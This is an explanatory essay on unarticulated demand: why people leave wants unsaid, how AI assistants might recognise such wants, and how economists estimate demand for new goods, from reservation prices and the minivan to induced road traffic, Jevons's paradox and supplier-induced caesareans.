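# Unarticulated demand: how AI systems could recognise wants that people cannot express, and the risks of acting on them

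## What is unarticulated demand, and why do people leave wants unsaid?

Unarticulated demand is the wants that people have, or would have if the option were open to them, but do not state. Several fields study it under different names. Transport economists ask how many people would drive on a road that has not been built. Designers look for needs that customers cannot describe, and philosophers argue about people who have stopped wanting what they cannot get. Researchers in AI and human-computer interaction have taken up the subject in the last few years, because AI assistants usually act only when told what to do.

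A few terms recur:

- A *want* is anything a person desires or would choose, whether or not it is good for them.
- A *need* is something a person requires in order to live or function well, whether or not they desire it.
- A *choice set* is the options a person actually has and knows about when they choose.
- *Revealed preference* is the practice of reading what a person prefers from what they choose.
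- An *infeasible want* is a want whose object the person cannot get, or believes they cannot get.
- *Latent demand* is demand that exists before supply and shows itself only when a suitable option appears at a bearable cost.
- *Induced demand* is the extra use that follows an increase in supply; economists dispute how much of it was latent and how much the new supply created.

Knowing what someone needs is not enough to know what they want. A person who needs company can find it at a table of eight or over tea with one friend, and may strongly prefer one to the other.

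A limit of revealed preference that matters even more here is that people can only choose from the options available to them. Suppose a café sells only tea and coffee, and a customer orders tea. The order is evidence that the customer prefers tea to coffee, but not evidence about whether they want hot chocolate. A customer who longs for hot chocolate and one who hates it may place the same order, and we could not distinguish them even from a year of receipts.

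### Why the question arises for AI

Developers train and steer AI systems largely using what people ask for, how they rate the answers, and what they do, such as clicking, buying or coming back. People request only what they think to ask for, their ratings compare only answers that a model has produced, and they choose only from the options on offer. If an option was available to nobody when developers collected the data, none of this evidence directly records how much people would have liked it.

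People often start with a vague goal and work it out as they go, but much current work assumes that they already know what they want. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), Jo, De Simone and colleagues argue that alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems act on people's goals, tend to treat the user as an oracle who has a definite aim and has merely left out some details. If that were true, a clarifying question would be enough. Personalisation does not solve the problem either. A record of past chats can show that someone codes in Python, but it contains little that helps with an unfamiliar task, especially when the task involves an option the person has never had. The paper draws on earlier research and a qualitative trial of two training methods, so it shows a gap in the methods but does not measure how often users are affected.

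*DiscoverLLM* (2026), a training method, responds to the same complaint. It teaches a model to help users form their aims, using simulated users modelled on the way people discover what they want by trying things, and it also improved satisfaction among real users. There is disagreement about whether unarticulated wants exist before the conversation or form during it, and the definition of unarticulated demand covers both cases. If the want already exists, the assistant's job is to find it, and the worst it can do is guess wrong. If the want forms during the conversation, the assistant needs much more caution, because it helps create the want it then satisfies.

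### Five reasons for silence

People leave a want unsaid for at least five reasons:

1. They have never imagined the option.
2. They know of it but think it impossible, or too dear.
3. They feel the want but find it hard to put into words.
4. Saying it would be embarrassing or risky.
5. They have given it up.

People leave wants unsaid for different reasons, which look identical from outside because in every case the person doesn't ask for what they want. A person who has never heard of an option, or who has the price wrong, lacks information. A person who keeps quiet out of embarrassment may have all the information they need, and could state the want if they felt safer. Someone else may feel a want but lack the words to describe it. Jo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for advice on being more productive when the real trouble is burnout. A person who has given up on a want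 may no longer actively desire it.

A method that draws out one kind of unstated want can fail to draw out another. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to interview people about what they would like from their feeds, then builds the feeds from real posts. The interview helps with wants that are half-formed or hard to phrase, but it still requires people to have some awareness of their needs, a limitation noted in the paper. It can therefore miss wants for things they have never imagined.

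### The gulf of envisioning

Users of language models are a well-studied example of people who do not know what they could ask for. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2024), by Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, starts from an older account of how people use machines, associated with the design theorist Donald Norman, which describes two gaps. The gulf of execution is between what the user intends and the actions the machine allows, and the gulf of evaluation is between the machine's output and what the user can make of it. Designers took the user's intention as given, which was reasonable for a calculator because its buttons show what it does. But a language model accepts almost any instruction in ordinary language, so the user has to work out beforehand what they want it to do.

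Subramonyam and colleagues call the resulting distance the gulf of envisioning and divide it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing what the task should be, or how to frame a goal so that the model can carry it out. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request. The intentionality gap is not having a clear idea of a good result, so the user cannot judge the one they get. In their example, someone asks for a toast for Taylor and gets something generic. The user knew that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf, and that the toast should last five minutes and include a joke, but did not see that these details were worth mentioning. The capability gap is closest to the unimagined option, because people will not ask a model to rewrite an appliance manual for a five-year-old if it has not occurred to them that a model could.

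The paper is theoretical and draws on cognitive science and an analysis of three existing interfaces. Later studies observed some people in the gulf. In *Touching or Chatting* (2026), blind and low-vision participants learned unfamiliar kinds of chart with an AI assistant. One woman struggled with the violin plot, which shows the spread of data as an outline of varying width, but she asked the assistant nothing "because I don't know what to ask it". She added that she would have had much the same difficulty with a human teacher, which suggests that the problem came more from being new to the subject than from the software.

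*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment on content feeds in which one group had a blank chat box for changing what they saw. Half of that group never opened it. Another group received an opening remark from the system, for instance that food and fashion made up 75% of their feed. They explored nearly twice as many categories as the first group while typing a twelfth as much. The paper's explanation is that editing a statement is easier than writing one from scratch. That is plausible, but exploring more categories doesn't necessarily mean that people got what they wanted.

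OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that, among subscribers on the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. Among active users of the company's business product, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used the reasoning models and 12% had never used search. Non-use is not proof of ignorance, since an employee with no data has no reason to analyse any. OpenAI also sells the product, so it has an interest in treating non-use as a gap to close. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports a subtler mismatch described by OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji: workers give AI tasks that are either too small, as if it were a search engine, or far too big.

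Asking an assistant what it can do is not a reliable way to find out. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), some users asked whether the model could run code or make pictures, and it sometimes claimed abilities it lacked. Others argued when it correctly said no. Users in that study tended to overestimate their assistants, so people can expect too much of an assistant as well as too little. Better models have not closed this gulf between what users expect and what assistants can do. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still count it among the core design challenges, and point out that new capabilities help users only as far as users can harness them.

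### An invitation to dinner

A woman with hearing loss turns down invitations to group dinners. When friends ask why, she says she likes quiet evenings. Live captioning, which turns speech into text on a phone or inside a pair of glasses while people talk, could now let her follow at least part of the conversation. She has not asked for it, and it is unclear whether she wants to go to the dinners.

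The woman is invented, but her situation is common. In *Living with age-related hearing loss and insights for hearing care* (2026), Jung, Shin and colleagues interviewed twelve people aged 74 to 87 at a welfare centre in Seoul, most of whom wore hearing aids regularly. One skipped reunions, or ate quickly and left, claiming to be busy. Another called gatherings "not enjoyable". *Perceived listening ability and hearing loss* reviewed 46 qualitative studies and found that people withdrew from social activities or declined them in nine of them. Deaf people whose families do not sign experience a harsher version, which *Education and health of children with hearing loss* calls "dinner table syndrome". They watch relatives talk, year after year, without understanding them.

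Until now she could either go and miss most of the talk or stay at home, and she stayed at home. She never had the option of going and following the talk, so her refusals are weak evidence about whether she wants that. People can decline something and still want it. Some participants in *Hearing impairment and daily-life fatigue* avoided noisy events in advance but felt torn, because they also wished to keep a social life.

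She may also mean what she says. In *A Longitudinal Framework to Describe the Relation Between Age-Related Hearing Loss* (2024), Motala, Johnsrude and Herrmann note that older adults may become more selective about company and focus on the relationships that matter most to them, and that a person with few contacts may prefer it that way. If that is true of her, there is no hidden want to find and the right response is to believe her, though anyone looking for unarticulated demand has a motive to overlook this possibility.

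But if it has never occurred to her that conversation around a table could appear as text, asking her what would help is no use, because she won't think to suggest captions. Someone has to tell her that they exist or, better, show her.

Or she may know about captions and have ruled them out. Money may be the reason. One of the people Jung and colleagues interviewed had a failing hearing aid and no income to replace it. She may also believe that captions won't work at a crowded table, which is partly true. Rhodin, Ersoy and colleagues (2025) tested four pairs of captioning glasses in a sound booth for *Comparison of augmented reality glasses for the assistive communication support*. The glasses captured between 77% and 100% of a standard sentence test in quiet, but only 20% to 45% of single-syllable words at 65 decibels, and all four had trouble with background noise. At a dinner, the reader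 also loses track of who is talking, because an ordinary phone app runs everybody's words together into one paragraph, as *SpeechCompass* (Dementyev, Parvaix and colleagues, 2025) describes.

Newer designs are better at showing who is speaking. In *VocalEyes* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues found that people reading plain captions in smart glasses identified the speaker 47.2% of the time, against 87.3% when the display added names and marked the speaker's face. All twenty participants had typical hearing and the meetings followed a script, so her results at a family table could be quite different. Enthusiasm would mislead her, so she needs an accurate account of what captions can do and their drawbacks, and ideally a trial.

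A third possibility is that she comes home from dinners exhausted and can only describe this as a liking for quiet. Motala and colleagues report that people with age-related hearing loss often adjust their habits, perhaps without noticing, before they realise that their hearing has changed. In that case, her statement would be sincere but incomplete. Suggesting captions would probably puzzle her, since she has not connected the tiredness with the listening. Going over the last dinner with her and offering a description she can correct is more likely to help.

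Embarrassment calls for a different response. She may know precisely what she wants but dread putting a phone in the middle of the table, because it would show everyone there that she has hearing loss. One of Jung and colleagues' participants pretended to have heard and answered "yes, yes". Of the 46 studies in the review, ten reported embarrassment and twelve reported stigma. She needs privacy and a device that draws little attention, rather than more facts about captions. This need affects the engineering, and Dementyev and colleagues object to systems that require every companion to register a voice sample, partly because users often want to be discreet.

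Finally, she may once have loved these dinners, gradually lost the ability to enjoy them and accepted the loss. *Understanding the psychosocial experiences of adults with mild-moderate hearing loss* describes one participant who even left the police, her childhood dream, although she had permission to stay. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference shaped by what a person can or cannot have. Someone who has stopped looking for a gadget may not be interested in hearing about one. A small dinner that is easy to leave would let her find out whether she still enjoys them. If she declines even that, her contentment also deserves some weight.

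These explanations can overlap or follow one another. Motala and colleagues describe a progression from tuning out at the table, to avoiding gatherings, to isolation, so a woman who kept quiet from embarrassment at sixty may have given up the dinners by seventy. An assistant that knows only that she declined cannot tell which explanations apply, and a response that suits one may not suit another. A cheerful demonstration of captions in front of the family might delight her if she had never heard of them, but it would humiliate her if she had spent years hiding her hearing loss from those same people.

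## How can demand be measured for something people cannot yet buy?

Economists face the problem of the missing option across whole markets, because sales records do not show what people would have paid for a product that was not on sale.

*Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) traces the standard approach to the British economist John Hicks. In 1940 Hicks wanted to compare how well off people were in two periods, but a good sold only in the second period had no price in the first. He solved this by giving the good a first-period price just high enough to reduce everyone's demand to zero, which economists call the reservation price. A person's reservation price is the highest price at which they would still buy, and a market's is that of the buyer willing to pay the most.

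### Two demand curves that look the same

Suppose that demand for a gadget follows the formula Q = 100 − 2P, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of people who buy one. Nobody buys at $50 or more, so $50 is the reservation price. If the price falls to $30, 40 people buy, and most of them would have paid more. The consumer surplus is the total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The keenest buyer gains almost $20 and the least keen almost nothing, so the surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × 40 × (50 − 30) = $400.

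Suppose instead that demand follows Q = 100 − 4P. The reservation price is only $25, so sales are still zero at $60, but they are also zero at $30.

| Price | Sales if Q = 100 − 2P | Consumer surplus | Sales if Q = 100 − 4P | Consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| $30 | 40 | $400 | 0 | $0 |
| $10 | 80 | $1,600 | 60 | $450 |

A shopkeeper who has only ever offered a gadget at $60, and has sold none, cannot tell how many people would buy it at a lower price. Zero sales show that nobody who knows about the gadget values it above $60, but this is compatible with strong interest at $50 and with no interest at any price. If the gadget has never been on sale, the shopkeeper has no sales evidence for even that upper limit.

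### Estimating the value after launch

Once a product is on sale, economists can see how purchases respond to its price, then extend the demand curve up to the price at which nobody would buy it. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) did this for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal General Mills launched in 1989, using 137 weeks of supermarket sales in seven American metropolitan areas. Hausman modelled how much shoppers spend on cereal, then how much of that goes on family cereals rather than adults' or children's, and then which family brand they choose. The model allowed some pairs of family brands to be closer substitutes than others, which matters because shoppers gain little from a new cereal if an old one is nearly the same.

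The estimated reservation price was $7.14 a pound, about twice the average price of $3.48. The consumer surplus came to about $78.1 million a year across the United States, or 31 cents a person. Hausman then accounted for General Mills being able to charge more for its older kinds of Cheerios, since some customers who stopped buying them would switch to the new kind. That reduced the gain to $66.8 million.

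These figures depend on an unobserved part of the curve, because no shop in the data charged as much as $7.14. As a check, Hausman drew a straight line that touched the curve at the actual price and followed it to zero sales. If the true curve bends inwards, as economists usually assume, this line gives a lower bound on the reservation price, which was still between $5.55 and $5.94. Hausman also tried a common type of curve on which a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. That curve never reaches zero sales, so the reservation price is infinite, and the surplus was about three times as large.

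Diewert and Feenstra show how much the estimated surplus depends on the choice of demand curve. The elasticity of demand, σ, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1% from its current level. If σ is constant along the curve and greater than one, the surplus equals spending on the product divided by (σ − 1). If the demand curve is a straight line, the surplus equals spending divided by 2σ. With σ = 3, a product on which people spend $100 yields a surplus of $50 under constant elasticity and about $17 under the straight line. The two curves have the same height and slope at the current price, so small price changes around that point cannot show which is right.

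The gap can be wider in practice. When Diewert and Feenstra fitted two models to frozen-juice sales in one grocery store, the estimated gain from two new products was about six times as large under constant elasticity as under a more flexible model. The shape of the demand curve accounted for roughly a factor of two. The rest arose because shoppers' estimated sensitivity to price was higher under the flexible model.

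In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, the economist Timothy Bresnahan raised a different objection. Estimating how shoppers respond to price requires price changes caused by costs rather than by demand. Hausman used prices in other cities to identify these changes, assuming that costs move together across the country while demand shifts are local. A national advertising campaign would break that assumption because it raises demand everywhere. If prices rise at the same time, shoppers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimate overstates the new cereal's value. Bresnahan remained unconvinced that such a close variant of existing cereals could be worth so much. I think his doubt is fair, because the lower bound does not help if the estimated slope of the demand curve is wrong.

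### The minivan

Petrin (2002) studied the minivan in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*. Ford had considered making one in the early 1970s, but its managers feared losing station wagon sales. Chrysler launched one in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year.

Petrin treated each vehicle as a bundle of characteristics, such as size, power and fuel economy, and modelled households as choosing the bundle they liked best for the price. To value the minivan, Petrin removed it from the model, worked out what the other vehicles would then have cost, and calculated how much money each buyer would need to be as well off as before.

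The estimate depended heavily on how the model represented people's tastes. The simplest version put the average buyer's gain at $13,652, on a vehicle that cost about $8,700. Allowing for unrecorded qualities that make some cars both more expensive and more attractive lowered the estimate to $7,414. It fell to $3,171 when households could differ in how much they valued each characteristic. When Petrin used survey data to make the model match the incomes, ages and family sizes of real buyers, it fell to $1,247.

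The early figures were so high because models of this kind give each household a random liking for each vehicle, which stands for everything the researcher cannot explain. Every new product gives every household another chance at a large random liking, so the model predicts enthusiasts for almost anything. In the simplest version, buyers disliked the minivan's measured characteristics and bought it because of their random liking for it. The household data reduced the model's reliance on random liking, which is a good reason to prefer the lowest figure.

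Even so, Petrin estimated the minivan's total benefit at about $2.9 billion over five years, nearly all of which went to consumers. In 1984, about 43% of consumers' gains went to people who did not buy a minivan, mostly because competition made other cars cheaper.

A model based on product characteristics could in principle estimate the value of a car that nobody has made, if the car recombines features people already buy. The model is less useful when the feature itself is new. Hausman doubted that the approach suited even some ordinary products, after trying it on French champagne and failing to find any effect of the bubbles.

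### When shops run out

The problem is milder when a product exists but is sometimes out of stock. Sales then show only the demand the shop could meet, and statisticians call such data censored.

Suppose a bakery opens for ten hours a day and bakes 20 rye loaves each day. On Monday it sells 16 over the whole day. On Tuesday it sells all 20 in the first five hours. Average sales are 18 a day, but that understates demand because there was no rye to buy for the rest of Tuesday. Customers bought 36 loaves during the 15 hours when rye was available, or 2.4 an hour. If they arrive at a steady rate, demand is about 24 loaves a day.

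If the bakery does not record the time of each sale, an analyst can treat Tuesday's demand as "at least 20" and look for the pattern of daily demand that best fits both days. Either way, the estimate relies on an assumption about demand during the hours or days when the shelf was empty. That assumption could be wrong, because Tuesday afternoon might have been quiet anyway.

Some customers who find no rye bread will buy white instead, which makes white bread look more popular than it is, so the analyst needs to know what was on the shelf at each moment. Changes in what is available can also show what buyers want. Petrin imagines three cars with a third of the market each, two of them roomy. If one roomy car disappears and the other ends up with two-thirds of sales, the people who would have bought the missing car evidently cared about room.

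All of this works because the rye was available some of the time. A loaf that the bakery has never baked has spent no time on sale, so it has no sales rate. The records also leave out customers who stopped coming because the rye ran out so often.

### Asking people in advance

One way to measure demand without sales data is contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a good and ask people what they would pay for it, or whether they would pay a particular sum. If researchers ask different people about different sums, the share who say yes at each sum gives a demand curve. Economists often use the method for things that have no market, such as a cleaner river, and it works the same way for a product that nobody has built.

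People spend nothing by saying yes to a hypothetical purchase, and they tend to say they would pay more than they do when the money is real. This is known as hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that had used the same method to measure both hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher, so dividing every answer by 1.35 would not correct the bias. The bias was smaller when people chose between options.

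The most direct remedy is to make some answers binding, for example by selling the product to randomly chosen respondents at the price they accepted. But this requires a product to sell. People may also undervalue something unfamiliar. Someone who cannot picture following a dinner conversation through captions may offer nothing for them, then find them valuable after an evening's use.

In conjoint analysis, respondents pick one of several versions of a product that differ in features and price, instead of naming a sum they would pay. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), the method is based on Kelvin Lancaster's idea that people value a product's attributes rather than the product itself. In early studies, people rated each version separately, unlike real shoppers, who choose one option over others.

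Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal and how much each extra dollar takes away. Dividing the first number by the second gives people's willingness to pay for the feature. If captions add 1.2 points to the appeal of a pair of glasses and each extra $100 removes 0.4, people would pay about $300 for the captions. This indirect method is useful because people find it hard to put a price on a single feature, as Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) point out in *Using LLMs for Market Research*.

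Conjoint answers are hypothetical unless respondents have to pay for what they choose. The method also covers only the features that researchers thought to include, so it cannot uncover a want for something that neither researchers nor respondents have imagined. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) note in *Innovating with Generative AI* that attachment to familiar products strongly affects whether people adopt new ones. Conjoint studies may miss this effect because respondents choose quickly between descriptions and do not have to give up anything they own.

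### Simulated consumers

*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) reports that a conjoint study of one product typically takes hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks. A language model can answer the same questions within hours, and companies already sell simulated customers for market research.

For products that already exist, simulating customers with a language model has had mixed results. Brand and colleagues repeatedly asked a model, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo, conjoint questions and analysed the answers as if they came from different people. The October 2025 version of their paper described the estimates of willingness to pay as realistic and comparable to those from human studies. By April 2026, they had revised this to say that the estimates were sometimes comparable but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed". A wrong sign means that the simulated customers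 would pay to avoid a feature that real customers want, or the reverse.

Further training on earlier human surveys helped with new features in the same product category, such as a projector built into a laptop. It did not bring similar gains for new categories, or for differences between groups of customers. This seriously limits the method's use for unarticulated demand, because it improves most where researchers already have human answers about something similar.

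*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) reports a more basic failure, in which a language model did not reproduce people's tendency to buy less as prices rise. The study varied the price of each of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal level, and asked the model and about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy. Fewer people said they would buy as prices rose. De Freitas and colleagues describe the original GPT-4 results as flat or upward-sloping demand curves. In the November 2025 version of Gui and Toubia's paper, which used GPT-4o mini, simulated purchases first rose with price and then fell.

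This happened because the model did not hold everything else constant. When Gui and Toubia raised a product's price and asked the model to fill in other details, it also gave higher prices for rival products and for the customer's last purchase. That is reasonable for real shops, where a high price often means an expensive shop or a good product. But how often people buy when the price happens to be $5, written P(buy | price = 5), can differ from how often they would buy if someone set the price to $5 and changed nothing else, written P(buy | do(price = 5)). A prompt that only states the price could mean either, so a more capable model would not necessarily give the answer the researcher wants.

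Adding details to the prompt can make simulated customers unrealistic in a new way. When the researchers specified the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost the same or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often ignore the rival's price.

Telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and the range it came from, worked better. This reduced errors in every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between simulated and human purchase rates fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still too large to be useful. Also training the model on the human answers reduced the gap to 11 points, even for groups of products left out of the training. However, those products were all ordinary supermarket goods, so the result is weak evidence for how well the method would work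 on a kind of product that nobody has seen.

In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the demand test with five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. All five failed with the basic prompt and passed once the prompt explained the experiment. Better reasoning alone had not solved the problem by August 2025, the date of the newest model tested, but the result does not show how current models would do.

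Simulations also tend to reproduce the average customer and lose the differences between people. This matters for new goods because the reservation price depends on the keenest buyers. A captioning device might be worth nothing to most people and thousands of dollars to a few, and an average would hide those few. Giving the model a detailed profile of a real person does not fully solve this. De Freitas and colleagues report that one set of these "digital twins" made more textbook-rational choices than the people they copied, and did not show the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it.

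A more cautious approach is to supplement a small human survey with simulated answers. *Agentic Economic Modeling* proposes surveying about 10% of the usual number of people and simulating the rest. De Freitas and colleagues describe methods that use the human answers to correct errors in the simulated ones. These methods can cut costs, whereas replacing people entirely with simulations can make the bias worse.

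Even a model that matched human answers perfectly would reproduce their hypothetical bias. Gui and Toubia compared their models with what people said they would buy, not with what they bought. For groceries, researchers could check both the models' answers and people's answers against sales records, but they can't do this for a product that has never been on sale.

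## When supply arrives, was the demand already there, or did supply create it?

A product that sells well after launch may have met a want that people had for years. It may also have changed how they live until they needed it, or been recommended to them by someone who profited from doing so. Sales figures can look the same in all these cases. Economists have studied the problem most closely for roads, because governments regularly build new ones and count the cars.

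### Moving along a demand curve, and moving the curve

When a wider road makes trips quicker, some people who used to stay at home or take the train start to drive. In 1999, the transport researchers Lee, Klein and Camus distinguished this from a slower effect. In the short run, people's homes and jobs stay where they are, so the extra traffic is a movement along an existing demand curve, which relates the number of trips to travel time. Over several years, people move house and firms relocate, and the short-run curve shifts outwards as they make more trips than before at any given travel time. Lee, Klein and Camus kept the term "induced demand" for the slower effect, but most writers use it for both.

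Suppose that drivers make 10,000 − 200T trips on a road each morning, where T is the travel time in minutes. At 30 minutes they make 4,000 trips. The city widens the road, the travel time falls to 20 minutes, and trips rise to 6,000. Five years later, builders have put up houses at the far end and demand has become 12,000 − 200T. Congestion has pushed the travel time back up to 25 minutes, and drivers make 7,000 trips. Under the original demand, a 25-minute journey would have attracted 5,000. So 1,000 of the 3,000 extra trips come from the quicker journey, and the other 2,000 come from the change in demand after the houses were built.

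The 1,000 trips are clearly latent demand, since the same people would have made them earlier at that travel time without any other change in their lives. The other 2,000 are harder to classify. A family that moved to one of the new houses may have wanted a garden for years without finding one they could afford within reach of work. If so, their demand for the drive is new but comes from a want they already had. A shift in the demand curve for a product therefore doesn't prove that anyone has acquired a new taste.

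The size of the effect also depends on where researchers count trips. VTPI, a Canadian transport policy institute, points out that a widened road attracts trips from other routes and other times of day, as well as trips that nobody made before. Researchers who counted only on that road would treat all these trips as new.

### Highways in 228 American cities

Duranton and Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011) avoided much of this problem by studying whole metropolitan areas. It used government data on interstate highways in 228 areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those twenty years, daily traffic on an average lane nearly doubled, from 4,832 to 9,361 vehicles.

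However, governments choose where to build roads. If they build where traffic is already growing, roads and traffic will rise together even if the roads cause none of the growth. Access Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* made this objection with evidence from Chicago, arguing that the correlation might show only that planners forecast traffic and build for it.

Duranton and Turner dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which here are facts that help predict how much highway a city has today but have no other connection with how much people drive there. They used three old maps, which showed exploration routes from 1835 to 1850, the main railway lines in 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. Explorers looking for an easy way across the country could not have anticipated modern traffic, but many interstates follow their routes. Duranton and Turner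 predicted each city's length of highway from the maps, then tested whether cities with more predicted highway had more driving, after allowing for differences in population, terrain and climate.

Their preferred estimate of the elasticity was 1.03, so 10% more highway led to 10.3% more driving on it. A simple comparison of cities gave 0.86, and a comparison of changes within cities over time gave 1.00. If governments had mostly built highways in response to traffic, the simple comparison should have given the highest estimate, but it gave the lowest. This suggests that, if anything, cities with weaker demand for driving got more highway, which is a good answer to the objection from Chicago.

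The exact figure is less certain. The exploration routes alone gave 0.75 and the 1947 plan alone gave 1.10. Earlier studies of counties, cities and states had mostly found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. In 2002, Patricia Mokhtarian and colleagues compared 18 widened stretches of California highway with similar unwidened stretches and found practically no difference in traffic growth over 21 years. Duranton and Turner's method is stronger than most earlier ones, but their "law" describes an average across American cities and may not hold for every road.

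They also estimated where the extra driving came from:

| Source | Share of the increase |
| --- | --- |
| Residents driving more | 9–39% |
| Lorries and other commercial traffic | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other major roads | 0–10% |

Together, these sources may explain between 33% of the increase (the sum of the lower figures) and 99% (the sum of the upper ones).

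Little of this traffic has to involve new wants. Drivers who switch roads were already making the trip. Haulage companies send more lorries because the route has become cheaper, and their demand depends on what their customers buy. People who moved to the area probably drove where they lived before. Some residents may have come to want things they had never considered, such as a weekly trip to a distant shopping centre, but traffic data, which record distances, don't show why people drive.

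Duranton and Turner's results for buses point more directly to latent demand. Cities with more buses did not have detectably less driving on their interstates. If buses take some drivers off the road and others fill the space, there must be people who would drive if the road were slightly clearer. In the working-paper version, they also found that a city's total demand for driving responded very strongly to its cost. But people who start making a trip after a small fall in its cost gain very little from it, so latent demand can be large and still be worth little to the people who have it.

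### Jevons's paradox

The same reasoning applies when a technology becomes more efficient. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that steam engines that needed less coal for the same work had led Britain to burn more coal. This is known as Jevons's paradox.

Let e be the work an engine gets from a tonne of coal and p the price of a tonne, so a unit of work costs p/e. If the demand for work has a constant elasticity σ, people buy k(p/e)^(−σ) units, where k reflects how much they want steam power at a given price. Dividing by e gives the coal they burn, kp^(−σ)e^(σ−1). Coal use rises with efficiency if σ is greater than one and falls if σ is less than one. If efficiency doubles, people use 2.8 times as much work and 41% more coal when σ = 1.5, but 41% more work and 29% less coal when σ = 0.5.

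Nobody's tastes change in this calculation, because k stays the same. Lower cost is enough to add uses that were previously too expensive. Real steam engines probably raised k as well, since people who took one cheap railway excursion might develop a taste for travelling by rail. We cannot tell from the total amount of coal burned how much of the growth came from each cause.

### When the seller also gives the advice

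Drivers can judge for themselves whether a trip is worth 25 minutes, but patients often cannot judge whether they need an operation, and the doctor who advises them may earn more if they have it. Economists call it supplier-induced demand when a doctor steers a patient away from what the doctor believes is best for the patient.

Early studies found more surgery in places with more surgeons, but surgeons may settle where more people need surgery. In 1994, David Dranove and Paul Wehner applied those studies' method to childbirth and got the absurd result that more obstetricians cause more births.

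Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings (1996) studied a change in doctors' incomes that had nothing to do with how ill their patients were. Between 1970 and 1982, the American fertility rate fell by 13.5%, which left obstetricians with fewer deliveries. Insurers paid more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, so doctors could recover some income by performing more caesareans. Gruber and Owings found that caesarean rates rose more in states where fertility fell more.

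The effect was small. A 10% fall in fertility went with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the caesarean rate, so the whole fall would account for less than one point, while the national rate more than tripled. Other explanations are also possible. Some mothers ask for a caesarean, and those who plan only one or two children may be more cautious about each birth. Doctors may operate because they fear being sued. Between 1989 and 1996, fertility again fell by about 10%, but caesarean rates fell by 13%. One proposed explanation is that managed care, in which insurers control treatment and costs more tightly, had removed much of the financial incentive. That is plausible, but it means that a falling birth rate does not reliably lead to more caesareans.

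Studies of fees have had similar problems. *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity* (Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, 1998) found more caesareans where Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid doctors a larger premium for them. A later replication using the same data, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, attributed much of this relationship to trends that happened to coincide. It still found an increase of about one percentage point in the caesarean rate for every extra $1,000 of premium.

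Johnson and Rehavi (2013) devised a better test in *Physicians Treating Physicians* by studying mothers who were doctors. If obstetricians can shift demand only because they know more than their patients, they should find it harder to do so when the patient is a doctor. Doctors were less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers, by 7% in California and 8% in Texas. Almost all of the difference came from operations after an attempt at labour, when the decision often depends on the obstetrician's judgement. The doctors and their babies also had fewer health problems.

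Johnson and Rehavi then compared Californian hospitals with different incentives. Some belonged to a health insurer that paid its doctors a salary, so neither the doctor nor the hospital gained from operating. Mothers who were not doctors had much higher caesarean rates in hospitals that profited from the operation, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both. Obstetricians may take extra care with a colleague regardless of what she knows, so medical knowledge may not explain the whole gap between mothers who were doctors and those who were not. But extra care for colleagues would not easily explain why the other mothers' rates depended on whether the hospital profited from caesareans.

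These mothers presumably wanted a safe birth before they met the obstetrician. Bad advice can create demand for an operation without creating a new want, by changing a patient's beliefs about how to get what she already wants. Better information can reduce that kind of demand, but it wouldn't necessarily remove a taste that someone had acquired.

### Galbraith and Hayek

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that producers created much of the demand in rich countries. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he challenged the usual defence of ever-higher production, that it satisfies people's wants. If people want things only because of advertising, or because their neighbours have bought them, then production "only fills a void that it has itself created". Galbraith called this the dependence effect, and concluded that satisfying such wants was less urgent than paying for neglected public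 services.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion did not follow. He argued that beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn almost everything they want from others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody wrote them, but this does not make literature unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to influence what people want, but argued that no single producer can decide it, because each competes with many others and with everything else in a person's surroundings.

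Galbraith's argument is strongest when the seller first makes people worse off. A company that persuades teenagers to be ashamed of their skin and then sells them a cream has at best put them back where they started. But a teacher who gives pupils a love of chess has added something to their lives, even if the teacher also sells chess sets. The argument holds only if most wants that sellers create are like the teenagers' want for the cream, and Galbraith did not show that they are.

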